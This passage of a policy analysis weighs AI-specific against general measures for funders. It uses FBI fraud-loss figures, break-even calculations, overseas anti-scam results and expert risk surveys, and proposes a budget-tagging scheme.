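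The list should include measures that somebody else would pay for, since these are easy to forget. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), Reuters reported that Meta had projected in internal documents that about $16 billion of its 2024 revenue, roughly a tenth of the total, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta also reportedly told staff not to take action that threatened more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $240 million. Requiring platforms to check their advertisers would cost a government little, but the platforms have a strong reason to resist it.

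### What AI adds, and how fast

One way to estimate AI's contribution is to break an attack into steps and model each step with and without a language model, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does for cyberattacks. This shows where attackers still get stuck, and so where spending on defense might do the most good. The method also covers changes in the number of attackers and attempts.

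Another way is to express AI-enabled harm as a fraction of existing harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) does this, but it leaves out the benefit of AI to defenders, so it probably overstates the net harm. It recommends better data from victim surveys, breach records, insurance claims and controlled tests.

Few funders can build such models, but most can follow one published figure from year to year, such as the AI share of fraud losses in the FBI's annual report. The next report will give the first indication of a trend. A share near 8.6 per cent would be double the current 4.3 per cent, while 5 per cent would be an increase of about a sixth.

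### A break-even example

The FBI counted $20,877 million in losses in 2025, of which $893 million (4.3 per cent) was AI-linked. Suppose two programmes cost the same, and an AI-specific one removes half of the AI-linked losses while a general one removes 5 per cent of all losses. Both effects are assumptions. The AI-specific programme would save about $447 million and the general programme about $1,044 million.

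The AI share at which the two would tie is

tie share = (general effect ÷ AI-specific effect) × (AI-specific cost ÷ general cost)

With these assumptions the break-even share is 5 ÷ 50, or 10 per cent, and above that the AI-specific programme is the better choice. If the share doubled every year from its 2025 average of 4.3 per cent, it would reach 10 per cent about 15 months after the middle of 2025, around September 2026. A funder who expected yearly doubling should therefore already prefer the AI-specific programme in December 2026. If the share grew by 50 per cent a year, it would reach 10 per cent in about August 2027, and at 20 per cent a year not until early 2030.

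| Assumption changed | AI-specific saves | General saves | Tie share | Time to tie if the share doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $447m | $1,044m | 10% | 15 months |
| General programme removes 2% | $447m | $418m | 4% | Already passed |
| General programme removes 10% | $447m | $2,088m | 20% | 27 months |
| Half of the blocked fraud returns without AI | $223m | $1,044m | 20% | 27 months |
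| AI-specific programme costs half as much | $447m | $1,044m | 5% | 3 months |
| True AI share is 12%, as in Gallup's count of scams | $1,253m | $1,044m | 10% | Already passed |
| Investment fraud only (AI share 7.3%) | $316m | $432m | 10% | 5 months |

Under-reporting does not change the tie at 10 per cent unless victims report AI-made fraud less often than other kinds. Gallup estimates that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than three times the FBI's total. Using that figure would more than triple both savings alike.

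The 5 per cent is ambitious for a single new programme but not absurd. The FBI's existing payment freezes and warnings to people in the middle of a scam protected about $905 million in 2025, equal to 4.3 per cent of reported losses. Cryptocurrency is a promising target. Complaints that mentioned it accounted for $11.4 billion of all losses and 74 per cent of AI-linked losses. A hold on suspicious cryptocurrency payments would reach the 5 per cent if it prevented one-eleventh of those $11.4 billion in losses, and it would also cut much AI-made fraud.

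Results abroad are encouraging, though they come from packages of measures rather than single ones. Australian scam losses fell by about a third, from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.0 billion in 2024 (National Anti-Scam Centre, *Targeting scams*, 2026), while the FBI's count of US losses rose by 60 per cent. Singapore's losses fell from over S$500 million in the first half of 2025 to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026 (Chua, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*, 2026). There is no comparison group for either country, and other causes may have contributed to the falls.

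General measures can also lose their effect as criminals adapt. Australian reports of text-message scams fell from 77,365 to 29,058 in 2025, but losses from scams that began online rose by 21 per cent, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Total losses rose by 7.8 per cent. Choice's *Scams getting worse where new protections won’t apply* warns that criminals are moving to online channels the government's new rules don't cover. Funders should therefore allow for fraud returning by another route, whether they fund a general measure or a detector.

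### Where the money would otherwise go

In the base case, the AI-specific programme prevents 43 per cent as much harm as the general one for the same money. By the break-even rule for diversion, it is still worth funding if less than 43 per cent of its budget would otherwise have gone to the general programme and the rest had no other good use. This threshold rises with the AI share. At a share of 10 per cent, the two programmes are equally good, and moving money from one to the other loses nothing.

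A funder can test whether AI funding diverts money from a general measure by asking the budget committee to fund that measure, under its ordinary name, for the same sum. If the committee agrees, the money did not depend on the AI label and should go to whichever measure prevents more harm. If it refuses, at least some of the AI money probably would not have been available without the label. The funder should ask separately whether the AI work would divert staff.

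### When a low AI share is no reason to wait

For some harms, a funder may need to pay for AI-specific measures while AI's recorded share is still close to zero. The clearest case is an irreversible catastrophe, because by the time the share rises it is too late. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which developers have to prepare before they have clear evidence that a model has the dangerous ability. The paper limits the argument to harms serious enough to damage humanity significantly, so it does not justify AI-specific measures against telephone fraud.

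The likelihood of such harms is a matter of opinion. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several anonymous rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave 18 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. For five, including weapons and cyberattacks, their average estimate stayed above 10 per cent even assuming practical countermeasures.

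A funder should not base a budget directly on these numbers. Saeri and colleagues say the numbers summarise belief, not real-world frequencies, and their definition of catastrophe covers very different outcomes, including more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Consumer Federation of America's estimate of $148 billion for online crime in 2025 would pass the financial threshold, although such losses are spread over many victims and are partly recoverable. If a funder discounts the experts heavily and assumes a 1 per cent chance over five years, a million deaths becomes 2,000 expected deaths a year, and $100 billion in losses becomes $200 million a year, less than a quarter of the AI-linked fraud losses in the FBI's count. The funder therefore has to decide which catastrophe a programme is meant to prevent before estimating the programme's value.

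Irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but not necessarily on AI, because general defences against epidemics also work against an AI-assisted one. AI-specific safeguards can stop some attacks before anyone falls ill, and the case for them is strongest where they cost little compared with the general defences.

Long building times are another reason to act early. A funder should judge a measure by the AI share when it starts working. If the share doubled yearly, it would be 34 per cent three years after the 2025 count, so a detection system that took three years to build could be worth ordering now. A detector that takes six months to build can wait until the share reaches about 7 per cent, because the share would be about 10 per cent when the detector was ready. The same reasoning applies to general defences. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which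 began before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

Some measures are available only to the company that develops the model. Shah and colleagues list protecting the model's weights from theft, limiting risky abilities to vetted users, and monitoring for misuse. The developer bears most of the cost, so a rule requiring these measures would use little public money, though it can hinder honest users such as virology students.

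Developers' control is likely to weaken over time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that the computing needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to do it for a tenth of that. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that rules based on computing power will miss capable small models, and proposes investing in media literacy, incident reporting and safeguards around the materials an attacker needs. Restrictions on developers are therefore best seen as a way to gain time, and a funder who supports them should use that time to build general defences.

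### Choosing the words

A funder should keep the AI label when the claim about AI is true and the label brings in money that a general measure would not get without it. A request for hospital backups could honestly read: "Ransomware already closes wards. AI may make attacks more frequent, and backups will help either way." Here ransomware is the main harm, and AI is only one reason for urgency. If AI-made attacks turn out to be rare, existing ransomware still justifies the programme.

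A stronger claim puts later budgets at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI label adds $4 million to a programme this year, but the committee will cut $6 million in each of the next two years if the predicted wave of attacks never comes. Because the cuts would total $12 million, the label is worth using only if the chance of that happening is below one in three. A funder can lower the risk by making a modest prediction with a date, such as "we expect AI's share of reported fraud losses to pass 10 per cent by 2028", and promising to move the money if it proves wrong.

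A measure's legal basis needs as much care as its title. DNA screening in the United States became binding through an executive order on AI and lost that legal basis when the next president revoked the order. A measure that covers more than AI should have its own legal authority, even if arguments about AI helped win support for it. For disinformation, a funder might mention AI in the budget request but leave it out of public campaigns, because warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt genuine videos.

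### A budget line that others can check

Budget offices could follow the FBI's complaint system, where the AI tag becomes available only after someone has chosen a single crime type. Each budget line would then record the harm first and AI second, which would keep totals for fraud or epidemics comparable from year to year. The budget tag should also show what AI has to do with the spending, which the FBI's tag does not. The table shows an invented example.

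| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm (one only) | Online fraud |
| AI tag | Yes: the programme looks for AI-made videos and voices |
| Would it work against criminals without AI? | No |
| Yearly amount | $10 million |
| Where the money came from | $7 million new; $3 million from a scheme that warns victims |
| Earlier plan for the scheme that lost money | $12 million a year |
| Staff | Four, two of them from the team that freezes payments |
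| Expected result | Removes half of AI-linked losses at participating banks |
| Review | June 2028, against similar banks that did not take part |

An outsider could work out from this line that the diversion fraction is 0.3 for money and 0.5 for staff. The fraction for money is below the break-even of 0.43 in the fraud example, but the fraction for staff is above it, so the office should hire two more people rather than move them from the freezing team. At the review, it can follow the last step of Bernardi and colleagues' cycle and expand, change or drop the programme.

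Offices could also publish how much they spend on AI-specific measures and how much on general ones. The OECD has a comparable figure for climate finance, estimating that 27 per cent goes to adaptation rather than to cutting emissions.

Offices are most likely to leave out the field for the earlier plan, because it reminds people of a promise. Without it, nobody reading the accounts in 2028 could tell whether the warning scheme's $9 million was a cut or the amount the office had always planned.
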